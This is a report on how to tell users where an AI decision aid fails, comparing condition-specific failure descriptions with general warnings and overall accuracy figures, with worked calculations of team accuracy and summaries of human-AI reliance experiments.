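# Telling Users Where an AI Decision Aid Fails: Specific Descriptions and General Warnings

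## Two ways to state an AI aid's limits

An AI decision aid is a program that proposes an answer to a question and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors use such aids to judge which patients are likely to return to hospital within thirty days, and judges use them to estimate who will reoffend. Every aid is sometimes wrong, and its supplier has to choose how to tell users so. The supplier can make a general statement, such as an overall accuracy figure or a warning that the aid may make mistakes, or can describe the conditions in which it fails.

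Take an aid that names the species of bird in a photograph. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, simulated one for an experiment and told participants that it was "90% accurate". They could also describe it more finely, because they had scripted its mistakes. On most pictures it was right 95% of the time. On pictures of cactus wrens and house wrens it was right 40% of the time, and on red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers 20%. (The two accounts do not quite fit together. On the thirty pictures each participant saw, the aid was right 22 times, or 73%. The researchers wanted an aid that looked worth using, and a test long enough to make both figures true would have been too long to run.)

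A user who is told that an aid is "90% accurate" can decide whether to use it at all. Someone who gets six birds in ten right will do better by accepting every answer, and an ornithologist who is right 97% of the time may as well ignore the aid. The figure doesn't help a user decide which answers to accept, since it applies equally to every picture. A description of where the aid fails lets the user treat each kind of picture differently. Seven of the aid's eight errors fall on the ten pictures of wrens and woodpeckers, so a user who knows this can check that third of the pictures carefully and accept the rest with more confidence than "90%" would justify.

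A *global limitation statement* describes an aid's limits in a way that applies equally to every case. A *condition-specific description*, which Cabrera and colleagues call a "behavior description", describes how the aid performs on a named subgroup. A *subgroup* is a set of cases that share a feature a person can state, such as reviews under fifty words.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers describe a known fault, such as the aid's failure on woodpeckers, while they work on repairing it, because they can't patch a neural network the way they patch ordinary software. Practitioners in earlier interviews reported that fixing one problem often made a model fail somewhere unrelated, and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find.

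### Reliance and its failures

*Reliance* is what a user does with the aid's answer, whereas trust is a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. A birdwatcher in a hurry may distrust the aid and still take its answer. To *override* the aid is to give an answer other than the one it proposed, such as entering "cactus wren" when it proposes "house wren".

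*Overreliance* is accepting the aid's answer when it is wrong, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole. *Underreliance* is rejecting the aid's answer when it is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning that a patient will be readmitted within a month.

Researchers do not agree on how to count these. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the definitions just given, while another ten used a stricter scheme from 2023 that also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that, under the stricter scheme, a user overrelies only if her first answer was right, the aid's was wrong, and she switched. Suppose a user would have misnamed a woodpecker without help, and the aid proposes the same wrong name. If she accepts it, she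 overrelies under the broad definition but not under the strict one, because the aid did not change her answer. The strict definition is better for working out what harm the aid did, but it can't be used for experiments that show the advice from the start, because it requires the user's answer before she sees the advice. This report uses the broad definition from here on.

*Team accuracy* is the share of final answers that are right when a person decides with the aid. If a user and the bird aid together get 26 of the thirty pictures right, team accuracy is 87%. Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report final accuracy, so it is the closest they have to a common measure, but people who use the aid differently can get the same score. A user who accepts all the aid's answers gets 22 right, as does one who corrects all four woodpecker errors but wrongly rejects four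 right answers on other pictures.

A person and an AI aid achieve *complementarity* when they are more accurate together than either is alone. For example, the person might score 70% alone, the aid 73% alone, and the two together 80%. This is a demanding standard, and a specific description of where the aid fails can improve on a general warning without meeting it.

The last two terms concern what the user knows. An aid's *error boundary* is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function

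f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

where x is the case, h(x) is the aid's answer, and the result is T if that answer is correct. (The *decision boundary* is something else: it separates the cases the aid labels "house wren" from those it labels "cactus wren", rightly or not.) Their example is a hospital classifier that errs for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure, and nowhere else.

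A user's *mental model* of the aid is her idea of how it behaves, for instance "it can't do woodpeckers". Bansal and colleagues write its simplest form as m : x′ → {T, F}, a guess about which cases the aid will get right. Here x′ stands for the features the person can see, which may differ from the features the aid uses. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets, which the records omit, while the classifier uses laboratory trends the doctor has not looked at. An error boundary defined by those trends is of little use to the doctor until someone translates it into something she can observe.

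People build mental models of an aid by trial and error, and they overestimate or underestimate the range of cases where it fails. If the aid fails on small circles, a user may conclude that it fails on all small shapes and override it too often, or that it fails only on small red circles and override it too rarely. A condition-specific description is meant to spare users this trial and error by stating part of the aid's error boundary.

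### From caveat to reason

Between "may make mistakes" and a full map of the errors there are several forms of statement.

| Form | Example | Cases it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| General caveat | "can give incorrect responses" | None |
| One overall figure | 90% accurate | None |
| Accuracy by subgroup | 20% accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Reviews with that feature |
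| Named confusion | Mixes up these two classes 80% of the time | Cases where the aid proposes either class |
| Reason for failure | Has access only to the prompt and the material passed to it | Whichever cases the user works out from the reason |

The caveat and the overall figure are global limitation statements, but only the figure lets users compare the aid's record with their own. Accuracy by subgroup and named confusions are condition-specific, and neither needs to include a number. Cabrera and colleagues' examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and an image captioner that often describes mountain climbing as skiing.

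A reason for failure is harder to place. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, the help page for a spreadsheet formula that sends a request to an AI model, put several of these forms side by side. It gave the general caveat in the table, advised against using the formula for numerical calculations, and explained that the formula has access only to the prompt and the context supplied with it. From that reason a careful user could infer that a question about some other sheet in the workbook would go badly, even if no one had listed the case. A less careful user would infer nothing. (The example is historical, or nearly so: according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, the company is withdrawing the formula.)

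*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people check what chatbots tell them, makes a different distinction, between cues in the response itself, such as a source citation, and cues about types of content that tend to go wrong. It classifies "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as a cue in the response. That seems odd, since the warning is the same whatever the response, so this report treats it as a global statement about the aid.

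The forms in the table all differ from a confidence score, which is a number attached to one case. Two woodpecker photographs may have scores of 55% and 97%, though the same description covers both. The score usually comes from the model, whereas a description comes from people who have tested the model on many cases and counted the results. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found that showing well-calibrated uncertainty for each case led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone. This finding applies to well-calibrated scores. A model that is confidently wrong about woodpeckers will give high scores to the answers the user should doubt, but the user could still learn of these errors from a description based on test results.

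None of these statements explains a single output, as a highlight on the patch of feathers that weighed heavily in the aid's choice of species would. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish explanations, which concern *why* a system produced an output, from behavior descriptions, which concern *what* it tends to produce. A reason for failure belongs with the behavior descriptions because it covers many cases. The distinction matters because explanations of single outputs have a poor record. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists many studies in which they failed to get people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and some in which they made matters worse.

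The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) sorts the help an aid can give into predictions, information about predictions, information about the model and its training data, and everything else. Confidence scores and explanations of single outputs count as information about predictions. Overall accuracy is information about the model. Accuracy on woodpeckers is also information about the model by its content, even when a developer prints it next to one particular woodpecker.

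### Content, timing and remedy

As that last possibility suggests, much of the discussion confuses what a statement contains with when the user sees it. Cabrera and colleagues mention that a description could appear beside every case, beside rare cases only, or just during training and the first few uses. Showing it more often is not always better, because people who see alerts continuously start to ignore them.

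A developer could give the woodpecker figure once, on a welcome screen, or print "90% accurate" beside every picture. Experiments tend to change content and timing together. In the bird task, everyone who worked with the aid read the overall figure beforehand, and one group also saw a description beside each of the ten pictures it applied to. A difference between that group and the others might come from the description's content, its timing, or both.

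Timing also affects whether users have to recognize for themselves that a warning applies. A user who read about woodpeckers on the welcome screen has to remember the warning and notice when it applies. If the software shows the note beside the picture, she doesn't have to do either.

The remaining choice is whether the statement includes a remedy. Cabrera and colleagues ask that a description be "actionable", meaning that it should help the user decide whether and how to override the aid. Microsoft's page did this for arithmetic when it directed users to ordinary spreadsheet formulas such as SUM. Sometimes an accuracy figure is enough to supply the remedy. If a review must be either genuine or fake and the aid is right on 20% of some subgroup, the opposite answer is right on 80%. With ten species to choose from, a user who rejects the aid's answer still has nine others, and the description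 has to name the species that the aid confuses to show which is likely. Sometimes no remedy exists. A doctor who learns that the classifier does badly for older patients with high blood pressure can only use her own judgement, which may not be any better.

### The claim under test

The claim is that describing the specific conditions under which an AI fails leads to better overrides, and so to higher team accuracy, than general statements of its limitations do. This is intuitive and has some early evidence. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) compared showing users an AI's confidence with telling them its strengths and weaknesses. Both helped people judge when to trust the AI, and the strengths and weaknesses may have helped slightly more. Blanchard and colleagues call targeted information promising but say the evidence for it is limited. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which tested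 explicit statements of an AI's limitations on lay users, describes itself as an initial step. None of this work explains where the benefit would come from or when to expect it. Breaking the claim into the premises it needs helps answer those questions.

1. *The failures can be described.* The aid's errors have to gather in subgroups that a person can state briefly. Bansal and colleagues name two properties that bear on this. An error boundary is parsimonious if it takes few features to express, and non-stochastic if it separates the errors from the successes cleanly. A classifier that fails for all young patients with low blood pressure, and for nobody else, needs one line. If it fails for nine in ten of them the line still helps. If its errors share no visible feature, there is nothing to write down except the overall rate.

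2. *The description is right.* The stated failure rate has to hold for the cases the user will meet, and the list of subgroups has to take in enough of the errors. Two quantities matter here. *Coverage* is the share of all the aid's errors that fall under a description, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among the cases the description picks out. For the thirty bird pictures, a description of the wrens and woodpeckers together has a coverage of seven in eight and an error ratio of 7/3. Describe the woodpeckers alone and coverage drops to a half while the error ratio rises to 4.

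3. *The user recognises the case.* Anyone can see that a review is under fifty words long. "Pictures of red-bellied woodpeckers" is a more awkward condition, because a user who can tell that she is looking at one has already answered the question she brought to the aid. A direct way to test this premise is *anticipation accuracy*, meaning how often a user correctly predicts whether the aid will be right on a case.

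4. *The user has a better answer.* On the woodpeckers she needs to be right more than one time in five to improve on the aid, and on the wrens more than two times in five. Doubt alone does not get her there. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a user may suspect an answer and never check it, or check it and still miss the error.

The claim depends on all four premises. If users cannot correct an error, an accurate description of it does not improve team accuracy and can lower it. For example, someone who doesn't know the birds and rejects the aid's answer on all ten wren and woodpecker pictures loses three right answers and may gain none. The following sections first work out how large the gain could be if all four premises held, then test each premise in turn.

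## How much naming the failure conditions can add

If all four premises hold, the team's gain in accuracy can be calculated. The calculations in this section are this report's own, except where a named source supplies them.

Divide the cases into subgroups. For each one, let p be its share of all cases, a the aid's accuracy on it, and h the user's accuracy when she answers alone. (This h stands for "human" and has nothing to do with h(x), which stood for the aid's answer above.) A user who knows only the two overall accuracies can do no better than accept every answer or ignore every answer, so she reaches at most

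max(Σpa, Σph).

A user who knows the accuracies in each subgroup can choose again in each one, accepting the aid's answers where the aid is better and giving her own elsewhere. She reaches

Σp·max(a, h).

The difference is the most that a condition-specific description can add, and it simplifies to

gain = min( Σp·max(h − a, 0), Σp·max(a − h, 0) ).

The first sum is the gain over the aid alone when the user answers for herself in the subgroups where she is better. The second is the gain over the user alone when she relies on the aid in the subgroups where it is better. The first sum is zero if the aid is better in every subgroup, and the second is zero if the user is. In either case, even a perfectly accurate description adds nothing.

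*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal model on the same comparison. The user groups cases that look alike to her into categories, and hands over the cases in a category if she expects the aid to perform better on them than she would. The setting differs in that she does not review what the aid then does. The model also assumes she knows how well the aid performs in each category, which is what a description would tell her.

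The formula leaves out the developer's ability to change a, which Greenwood and colleagues take into account. In their example, if users never trust an AI flight-booking agent with business trips, the developer can drop those trips from the training data and make the agent better at personal ones. Likewise, a developer who knew that users would always name the woodpeckers themselves could train the bird aid for the other pictures.

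### Thirty pictures

For example, among the thirty bird pictures in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the aid is right on 19 of the 20 ordinary pictures, two of the five wrens and one of the five woodpeckers.

A user who is right 60% of the time on every kind of picture should accept all the aid's answers if she knows only the averages, which gives a score of 73.3%. If she knows the subgroups, she should accept the aid's answers on the twenty ordinary pictures and name the birds in the other ten herself. She can expect to get six of those ten right, for a total of 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other users.

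| User's accuracy on every kind of picture | Best score knowing only averages | Best score knowing the subgroups | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| 40% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 10 |
| 73.3% | 73.3% | 87.8% | 14.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 93.3% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The gain is largest for a user who is exactly as good as the aid on average. A weaker user's own answers improve less on the aid's bad ones, and at 20% accuracy she is no better than the aid even on woodpeckers. A stronger user could do well without the aid, so she gains only from its small advantage on ordinary pictures.

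Users are better at some pictures than others, and this matters more than their average accuracy. Imagine two users who each get 60% of the thirty pictures right alone. The first gets 75% of the ordinary pictures and 30% of the wrens and woodpeckers, as one might expect if those birds are hard for everybody. With the description she reaches 75%, a gain of 1.7 points. The second gets 80% of the wrens and woodpeckers and 50% of the rest. With the description she reaches 90%, a gain of 16.7 points. The second user gains about ten times as much, although both have the same aid, the same description and the same accuracy when working alone.

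*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a team can achieve complementarity even when the person and the algorithm both do worse on the same kind of case. For example, a user who gets 90% of ordinary pictures right and 50% of wrens and woodpeckers shares the aid's weakness, but less severely. She scores 76.7% alone and can reach 80% with the description.

The description only needs to be precise enough to show whether the aid is more or less accurate than the user. For a user who is right 60% of the time, "often wrong on wrens and woodpeckers" is as useful as the exact rates. A user who is right 30% of the time needs the rates to see that she should rely on the aid for wrens but on her own judgment for woodpeckers.

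Questions with only two possible answers are different, because reversing answers that are right 20% of the time makes 80% of them right, whatever the user knows. If the aid judges whether thirty hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with the same pattern of errors as the bird pictures, a user with no skill who reverses its answers in the 20% subgroup gets 25 right. If she also reverses them in the 40% subgroup, she gets 26 right, or 86.7%. But a developer who trusts those rates could have the software reverse the answers before anybody sees them, so asking a person to do it has little point unless she can beat 80% by reading the reviews.

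### Doubting every answer equally

Suppose a general caveat leads the user to set the aid's answer aside and work out her own on a share q of the cases, without regard to subgroup. Her accuracy is then

(1 − q)·Σpa + q·Σph.

As q rises, accuracy moves from the aid's average towards the user's, so the caveat helps only if she is better than the aid on average. Answering another tenth of the pictures herself lowers the 60% user's accuracy by 1.3 points. It raises the 90% user's by 1.7 points, though she would do even better by ignoring the aid. If a user doubts the aid equally on all cases, her accuracy can never exceed max(Σpa, Σph), the higher of the two averages.

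Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for questions with two answers, final accuracy equals correct acceptances plus correct overrides, while the aid's accuracy equals correct acceptances plus wrong overrides. The user and aid together therefore beat the aid alone only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. In their example, an aid makes ten decisions and gets seven right. A user who overrides three of them at random should expect to correct 0.9 errors and spoil 2.1 right answers, which lowers expected accuracy to 58%. Overriding only the three wrong answers raises it to 100%. Their earlier conference paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, concludes that when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, following the aid more often raises expected accuracy. Reassurance would therefore work better than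 a warning for these users.

A rise in overrides is therefore also poor evidence that a warning worked. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the answers they override.

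However, people do not doubt at random. A novice who can't tell two kinds of wren apart may still see that a wren labelled as a woodpecker looks wrong. Suppose a caveat prompts the 60% user to look again at all thirty pictures, and she doubts four of the aid's eight errors and two of its 22 right answers. She replaces all six with her own answers. On average she fixes 2.4 errors and spoils 0.8 right answers, so the team gets 23.6 pictures right, or 78.7%. That is more than the 22 the aid gets right alone, even though she knew nothing in advance about wrens or woodpeckers. At 60% accuracy, she improves on the aid as long as she doubts more than two wrong answers for every three right ones.

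So the limit of max(Σpa, Σph) applies only to users who see nothing useful in the individual case. Some of Cabrera and colleagues' participants who had received no description still reported that the aid failed on the groups in question, and one wrote that it got the main class of bird right but might get the subclass wrong. A description adds less for such people than the formula suggests, because it repeats part of what they have already noticed. It adds most where the aid's errors look plausible.

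### Coverage, error ratio and the user's skill

How much a specific description can add depends on which errors it picks out. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaching people about groups of cases that score well on both coverage (wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers) and the error ratio (wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group). A description such as "complex problem solving" might cover many errors, but it would also include many cases the model gets right. The measures for the bird aid are below.

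| Cases picked out | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpeckers | 4 | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| Wrens | 3 | 2 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Wrens and woodpeckers | 7 | 3 | 87.5% | 2.3 |
| Ordinary pictures | 1 | 19 | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| All thirty | 8 | 22 | 100% | 0.36 |

The bottom row is the general caveat. "May make mistakes" covers every error the aid will ever make, and its error ratio is just the aid's overall record. The wren and woodpecker descriptions give up one error in eight and in return cut the pictures the user has to doubt from thirty to ten. (What happens to the eighth error, which no description mentions, is a separate problem that comes up later.)

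The error ratio r is another way of writing the aid's accuracy a in the group, since a = 1/(1 + r). A user should override there only if her own accuracy is higher than a. Stringham and colleagues treat a ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching, which means the aid is wrong at least one time in three. At that threshold the aid is right 67% of the time, so a user who is right 60% of the time would do worse by overriding every answer. They say that the threshold depends on the application, and that in medical diagnosis even a group with one wrong answer in four may deserve attention. A doctor could use such a warning to order another test rather than to override.

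The two measures and the user's skill combine into one expression. If E is the aid's overall error rate and h is the user's accuracy on the group, then overriding throughout the group, compared with accepting everything, changes team accuracy by

coverage × E × [h − (1 − h)/r].

For the 60% user, the woodpeckers add 0.5 × 26.7% × [0.6 − 0.4/4], or 6.7 points, and the wrens add 3.3, for the total of ten points in the earlier table. The term in brackets is 1 for a user who is always right, because she corrects every error the description covers. It is zero when she is only as accurate as the aid on those cases, and negative when she is less accurate, because she then introduces more errors than she corrects.

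Coverage × E is therefore the upper limit on the gain, however skilled the user. Results from Stringham and colleagues suggest how low that limit can be. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the 49 educational standards the problems test, then looked for standards with an error ratio of at least 0.5. Five standards met that threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and contained 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for GPT-4o, the stronger model, and it contained 11.2%. If GPT-4o had been wrong on 10% of the problems (an illustrative figure), a person who corrected every error under that standard would have raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Both models are now old, and sorting the problems differently might have picked out more of the errors. Still, such a low limit would make it hard for an experiment to detect any benefit, however well participants used the description.

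A ceiling on accuracy also hides what users have learned. The 20% user might recognise every woodpecker picture and know not to trust the aid on it, yet score the same as if she had never read the description. Stringham and colleagues make this criticism of studies that judge such teaching by team accuracy alone.

### Simple and noisy error boundaries

The calculations so far compare a user who knows the subgroups with one who doesn't, but a user can also learn the subgroups from experience if somebody tells her each time whether the aid was right. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people do this, using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On a simulated assembly line, an AI system called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgement or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer.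 Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. The true rule for defects was random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam.

In the simplest conditions, Marvin erred on every object that had a particular pair of features, such as red and square, and on no others. Workers' choices moved closer to the ideal over the rounds. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, made most of her mistakes before about round 45. Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, and generally lower when objects had more visible features.

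The researchers then made the boundary noisy by varying the chance of an error on objects that fit the rule and on objects that did not.

| Chance of error where the rule applies | Chance of error elsewhere | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rises to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rises to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rises to 100%, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | Stays close to 50% |

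The 100% figures come from best-fit lines through the rounds, and dropping the lowest-scoring quarter probably inflates them, but the contrast with the last row is still large. Workers could learn from a single error when Marvin was always right outside the rule, but they had no clean pattern to find once errors could happen anywhere.

The payoffs also make the last condition harder. A wrong acceptance costs four times what a right one earns, so accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting was still the best choice. But it earned an average of one cent per object instead of four, so a worker who computed everything gave up little.

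Most real aids resemble that last row. The bird aid makes mistakes on ordinary pictures as well as on woodpeckers. If people can't find such a boundary by trial and error, even with feedback after every decision, telling them where it lies could help a lot. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, since their workers got feedback but no descriptions. The compute button also guaranteed a right answer, which removed the fourth premise, so the experiment is evidence about learning the error boundary and not about correcting errors. Few studies have followed up, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on the same subject, still reports that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

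### Relying too much, or in the wrong places

When a team falls short of its potential, the user may be accepting the aid's answers too often or too seldom, or accepting the right number but the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from an ideally rational decision-maker who chooses between her own answer and the aid's. Her *rational baseline* is the better of always following the aid and always following herself. Her *rational benchmark* is the best she can do by choosing case by case with all the information on display. If the only information is the subgroup, the baseline is max(Σpa, Σph) and the benchmark is Σp·max(a, h), the two quantities in the gain formula.

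They then ask what the rational decision-maker could score if she had to follow the aid exactly as often as the real user did. The benchmark minus that score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. That score minus the real user's score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the aid on the wrong cases. They express both losses as fractions of the difference between baseline and benchmark.

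For the 60% user and the thirty pictures, the baseline is 22 right and the benchmark is 25. (Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the user's answer and the aid's differ, but it is simpler here to count the pictures she answers herself.) If she answers the five woodpeckers herself and accepts the aid's answer on everything else, she gets 24 right. That is the best anyone with her skill could do by answering only five pictures, so the one-picture shortfall is all reliance loss. If she instead answers ten pictures, the ideal number, but spreads them evenly over the thirty, she gets 20.7 right on average. Her reliance loss is then zero, and the shortfall of 4.3 pictures is all discrimination loss. A warning to rely on the aid less could help her in the first case but would make matters worse in the second. Naming the wrens and woodpeckers would help in both.

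Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier experiments to see whether people lost more by relying on an aid the wrong amount or by relying on it for the wrong questions. In the most informative experiment, published by Gagan Bansal and a different team in 2021, people answered multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test with an aid about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had speculated that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the aid too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the aid's answers on the wrong questions. People working with the aid did better than either the person or the aid alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that designers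 should help users distinguish where the aid succeeds from where it fails, instead of trying to adjust users' overall trust. This is close to an argument for describing the specific conditions in which an aid fails, though none of the three experiments included such a description.

In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The aid consistently outperformed them, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline and hardly any design could have produced complementarity. This is a real example of the formula's zero-gain case. The experiment also complicates the division between warnings that affect reliance and descriptions that affect discrimination. Telling people the aid's overall accuracy left a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words that influenced it, with a similar reliance loss. Users who know the aid's accuracy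 can weigh it against their own confidence about each review, so perhaps even an overall figure helps them decide when to rely on the aid.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some had to commit to a prediction before seeing the aid's. Their reliance loss was lower than for people who saw the aid's prediction from the start, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Making people predict first apparently brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose which cases to rely on the aid for.

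One reason for caution is that Guo and colleagues' benchmark overstates how much real users lost by choosing badly. Each question or defendant carries so much information that few cases repeat, and their main analysis treated the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight. They repeated the analysis with similar cases pooled and report the same conclusions. They also note that discrimination loss has two possible causes, because a user may misjudge how likely the aid is to be right on a case or how likely she is to be right herself. Describing the aid's failures corrects only the first mistake. A user who gets 30% of wrens right but believes she gets half right will override an aid that she has read gets 40% right, and will identify fewer wrens correctly as a result.

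## What general warnings and overall accuracy figures do

If a warning makes a user doubt every answer equally, she can't do better with the aid than whichever of them is more accurate alone. Only experiments can show whether real warnings make users doubt every answer equally. Researchers have measured both how much people say they trust an aid and how often they follow it, and the two don't always match.

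### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had nearly 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers predict the outcomes of speed dates. Workers read about two people who had met at an event, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. In the first experiment, some workers read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and saw the figure again beside every prediction. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. But all four models made the same predictions on the forty dates in the experiment, so any difference between the groups came from the figure they had read.

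After judging twenty dates, each worker saw her own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Before seeing these scores, workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate changed their answers to match the model's more often than workers who had read a lower figure or none. Their trust ratings, on a scale of one to ten, followed a similar pattern. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched and 5% of the variation in trust. After workers saw the scores, it accounted for about 1% of each. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

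Two further experiments varied the model's accuracy in the first half. When the model scored 55%, workers who had read that it was 60% accurate and workers who had read that it was 90% accurate went on to follow it about equally often. When it scored 100%, the stated accuracy still affected how often they followed it. The last experiment used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and there the stated accuracy had an effect even after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two figures were further apart.

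Workers mostly did not turn against a model that fell short of its advertised accuracy. In the first experiment, workers in all ten groups followed the model more after the feedback screen, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues' best explanation is that workers compared the model's score with their own, and only 68 of 1,994 had done as well as the model. In the one exception, a model advertised at 90% scored 55%, and workers who had scored even lower did not follow it significantly more often than before.

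Yin and colleagues did not separate following the model when it was right from following it when it was wrong, so their results can't show whether an accuracy figure helped anyone tell the two apart. But nearly all the workers were less accurate than the model, so following it more often would probably have raised their scores anyway. The researchers suggest having people make some predictions on their own before using a model, so that they can judge how much to rely on it. Making those predictions gives people their own accuracy to compare with the model's, which they can't get from a statement about the aid.

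### Trust ratings and behaviour

Stating an AI's accuracy can raise people's trust in it even when that accuracy is no better than chance. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text with a machine's help. They trusted the machine more when they read that it was 50% accurate, which is chance level for a question with two answers, than when they read no figure. Trust was higher still at 87%. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, trust fell almost to the level it had without a figure. Perhaps people had seen the percentage without working out what it meant.

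Later results give less support to the idea that any accuracy figure raises trust. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust in the machine's predictions. In Yin and colleagues' study, workers who were told the model was 60% accurate behaved much like those given no accuracy figure. People in the 2020 experiment also trusted the machine's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they were evidently getting some information from the cases themselves.

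*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested a Scheduling Assistant that looked for meeting requests in the text of emails. Before using it, people saw one of three designs: an indicator of the assistant's expected accuracy, an explanation with examples of how it detects requests, or a control that let them influence its decisions. Mohanty (2020), in a university course summary of the same title, reports that all three preserved users' satisfaction. This is encouraging for developers who worry that publishing an accuracy figure will lose them users, but a satisfied user may still accept the assistant's mistakes.

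An encouraging accuracy figure also doesn't ensure that people follow good advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a visual pattern, and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They solved 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the 76% held for these puzzles, they would have gained another 26 points by accepting every answer the AI gave. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. Since everyone was told the 76% figure, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

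As Ibrahim and colleagues note, people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so a statement about a system can change what they do without changing their trust ratings. An experiment with a simulated drone swarm shows this.

### Which figure to give

In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), sixty students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and they looked for a person in drone photographs. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a person and otherwise stayed silent. The students could act on the detector's answer or switch to the photographs and check. Each student did fifty trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and fifty with one that was right 90% of the time.

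Earlier studies of such figures had produced mixed results, and Du and colleagues suspected this was because the studies had given people different kinds of figure. They compared three kinds, showing each to a different group. One group saw the overall figure. Another saw the *predictive values*, which are how often the detector was right when it raised an alarm and how often it was right when it was silent. The third saw the *hit rate* and *correct rejection rate*, which are the share of threats that set off the alarm and the share of harmless scenes that did not. The figures stayed on the screen throughout. The table gives the results for the less reliable detector.

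| | Overall figure | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students read | 74% | 54% for alarms, 92% for silence | 87% and 69% |
| Trust rating, out of 100 | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Accepted a silence without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Accepted an alarm without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Right about the threat | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Total score, out of 15 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |

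Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but behaviour did. Students who knew that the detector was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent accepted its silence without checking far more often than the others. They also seemed warier of alarms, though that difference was not statistically significant.

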